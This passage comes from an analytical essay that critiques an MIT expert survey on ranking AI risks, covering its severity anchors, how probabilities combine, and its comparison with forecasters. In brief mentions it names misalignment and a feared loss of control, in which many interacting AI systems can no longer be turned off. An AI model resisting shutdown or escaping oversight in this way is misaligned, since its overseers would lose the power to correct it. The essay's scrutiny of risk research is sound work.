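The rating for environmental harm needs the most caution. Only 34 experts rated this risk, fewer than for any other, and their comments varied widely. One thought good corporate governance would keep the damage minor or moderate, while another thought the environmental crisis was already severe without AI and expected AI to make it worse. The experts estimated a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with mitigation, whereas the incident tracker shows almost no direct environmental damage, though it misses gradual harm. They may also have been rating the whole environmental crisis instead of AI's share of it.

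### Ten routes to the top level

The 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities is the chance of reaching the top level in any of ten areas, and the top level is much easier to reach in some areas than in others. The figure is not the chance of a million deaths, the example newspapers and press releases naturally use to illustrate "catastrophic".

Suppose a risk has a 2 per cent chance of reaching the catastrophic level in each of ten areas, and the areas are independent. Its chance of reaching that level in at least one area is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If it could cause harm in only one area, the chance would be 2 per cent. Using the highest level across areas therefore favours risks that affect many of them. That may be reasonable, but the combined figure doesn't show which area was responsible.

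Financial loss is probably the easiest way for a harm to reach a high severity rating. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers each earning $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion and therefore catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The same participant noted that if 200 graphic designers each earning $50,000 lost a year's work, the damage would exceed $1 million, which is enough to count as substantial.

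A careful rater also can't put any points on negligible or minor for a risk if AI has already caused a few deaths or a few million dollars of damage of that type. One participant gave no points to minor harm from competitive dynamics because a teenager had already died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and the participant blamed competition between companies for such chatbot designs. If many raters reasoned this way, most of the points would go to the top three levels, which could be one reason the highest means are so close together.

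The scale also has a gap between severe losses, which end at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion. One participant asked where to put a loss between the two. The catastrophic threshold was originally $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey in advance considered that too low because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage every year. The team raised the threshold and accepted the gap, since a sixth level to fill it would have made the survey harder to complete.

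The participants do not seem to have read the threshold in the same way either. Those who commented on fraud and cyberattacks put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, presumably by dividing $100 billion by five. On that reading, losses from an ordinary crime wave could add up to a catastrophe by 2030. Another expert could have imagined a single disaster costing $100 billion. California's law requires a single incident, but the study's anchors don't specify whether losses can be added together, so two experts with identical forecasts could give very different probabilities.

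The researchers accept that the anchors may not match across areas. They write that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They defend the scale as the best available, since experts needed some common measure to compare such different risks, and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on better anchors. A simpler first step would be to ask experts in the next survey which area of harm decided each rating, which would show how often ratings were based on money and how often on deaths.

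### What the risks have in common

The categories overlap, which complicates combining their probabilities. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm fits both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". It might also result from competitive dynamics, if a company released the system too early, and from governance failure, if no regulator stopped it. One expert gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms. Another gave lack of transparency only a low chance of harm because other categories already covered its consequences. Both views are reasonable, but they would count the same disaster under different categories.

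Competitive dynamics may therefore rank high because experts counted harms that also appear under other risks. Counting this way makes sense for a government looking for causes to address, since slowing a race could prevent several types of disaster at once, but an insurer adding up losses would count the same harms more than once.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, warns against combining the probabilities into one overall figure. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85 per cent. If they all described the same few disasters, the overall chance might be little more than the 21.5 per cent for the highest risk. The study can't show where the overall chance falls between these figures.

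A participant also asked what to compare the harm with. The example was a formula that estimates kidney function less accurately for some groups of patients, who therefore miss out on transplants, and some of them die waiting. An assessor could count all those deaths as harm from the formula, or only the deaths that would not have happened with the most likely alternative, such as a blood test that many of the same patients couldn't afford.

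Vasco Grilo made a broader version of this criticism in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post summarising the study. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If they stayed about the same, AI might not have increased the risks, and experts might connect it with every danger because it is becoming part of everything.

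This objection is fair for risks such as inequality, disinformation and environmental harm, which existed long before modern AI. A future survey could address it by collecting two estimates, one for the world as it is and one for a world without further AI. The objection is weaker for misalignment, because that risk wouldn't exist without AI.

### Experts and forecasters

The experts' estimates are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tournament forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The lowest figure among the study's top five is about 37 times the upper end of that range.

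The definitions explain part of the difference. One tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, compared with the study's one million, and the study's experts could also assign the top level for financial, political or privacy harm. The study describes its results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, and cites a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. But 1,000 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, so this comparison is also inconclusive. The best test would be to give forecasters the same questions and anchors as the experts.

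The researchers chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes detailed knowledge. They concede that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Experts who rate only their own fields may be even more worried, since many presumably chose those fields because they thought the problems were serious.

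If every expert exaggerated the chance of catastrophe by the same factor, correcting the estimates would not change how the risks rank by that chance. For example, dividing all the estimates by 50 would leave dangerous capabilities at 0.43 per cent and false information at 0.26 per cent. The ranking by mean severity could change, however. If the experts' other points kept their proportions, each risk's mean would move towards its average severity without a catastrophe as the chance of catastrophe shrank. Among the top five, false information would then rank first and dangerous capabilities last.

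Specialists in one field could also exaggerate more than those in another, which would change both rankings. The list of concerns is a partial check, because every expert could choose from all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities are near the top of that list too, so it is less likely that they rank high only because their specialists exaggerated.

An average can also hide disagreement. If 19 experts give a risk a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and one gives it 80 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, which none of them believes. The team reports that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no past cases to count, such as misalignment. Such disagreement may partly explain why all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent even with mitigation.

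The researchers and their institutions still draw strong conclusions from the numbers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, compared the results with nuclear power and aviation and called them "a call to arms".

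But regulators in those industries can draw on accident records and engineering tests, while the study's figures are the average beliefs of a panel. The paper describes 10 per cent as a reference point, not an objective threshold, and warns that small changes to the anchors could move individual risks across it. The headline count of 18 risks is therefore uncertain. The case for action depends less on the exact figures, because even a tenth of the estimate for dangerous capabilities would be a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years.

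### Breadth, irreversibility and the test harms

The experts did not rate breadth or irreversibility separately, though some anchors reflect them. A privacy breach moves from minor to substantial when it affects more than 1,000 people, and environmental damage counts as more serious the harder it is to reverse. But the financial anchors don't distinguish a loss that insurers repay within a year from one that ruins families for life.

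Stereotyped images, one of the three test harms, fit the study's category of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation. A rater would choose negligible if they saw the images as "noticeable bias" and substantial if they saw a widespread pattern of discrimination.

The Dutch childcare benefit case would rate as substantial under the rights anchor, which covers major violations that affect thousands of people. If the €1.7 billion in compensation is a rough guide to the financial loss, the case is severe on that measure, and that becomes its final rating because the highest level applies. The rating would be the same if the state had repaid every family within a month, before anyone lost a home.

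Loss of control has no category of its own, though it would be catastrophic if it killed more than a million people. A rater could put it under misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency or multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact. One participant feared a combination of these, in which people depend on millions of interacting systems and can no longer turn them off. Splitting the risk among four categories might make each part look less urgent than the whole.

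Some researchers think AI systems themselves could be harmed, and the taxonomy includes AI welfare as one of the 24 risks. But none of the ten areas of harm covers AI systems, and participants did not know how to rate this risk. The team left it out of the main charts and warned readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant. The ten areas do not cover animals either.

### Who is exposed and who should act

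Experts also rated seven groups, from AI developers to people affected by AI decisions, on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it, using a scale from 1 to 5. They considered users and affected people highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but at most moderately responsible for addressing it. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

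A company that ranked risks by the danger to itself would therefore produce a very different list from the experts'. The researchers call this a moral hazard, meaning that most of the harm falls on people other than those who could prevent it. They argue for laws, liability and compulsory insurance that would make developers pay for the risks they create.

For vulnerability, the experts reached consensus on 81 per cent of the cases they rated as extreme, but on only 14 per cent of those they rated as moderate. Consensus required at least 90 per cent of the answers to fall within one point of the median. The team did not apply this test to severity, so the severity ranking is an average of the panel's views, not an agreed list.

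Some participants rejected the majority's view of responsibility. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that if manufacturers had to answer for every crime committed with a knife, they would make only blunt ones. Another thought that companies replacing their staff with chatbots, not the chatbots' developers, should look after the workers, just as makers of solar panels don't owe compensation to coal miners. These comparisons work better for harms that depend on a customer's choice than for harms from a dangerous ability that the developer built into the model.

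The experts also rated 14 sectors and found information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Broad sectors can also hide vulnerable groups. Accommodation, food and other services received low to moderate ratings, but that sector includes charities as well as hotels and hairdressers. One participant cited the 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross, which exposed the data of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons and families separated by war. A government that protected sectors in order of their average rating would be late to protect such organisations.

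According to MIT Sloan, the team will next study public documents from AI developers and other large companies to see whether the companies' responses are proportionate to the experts' concern. The result will depend on whether the team ranks the risks by concern or by severity. A company that worked hard on overreliance and ignored competitive dynamics would look sensible under the concern ranking, but careless if the team used severity instead.
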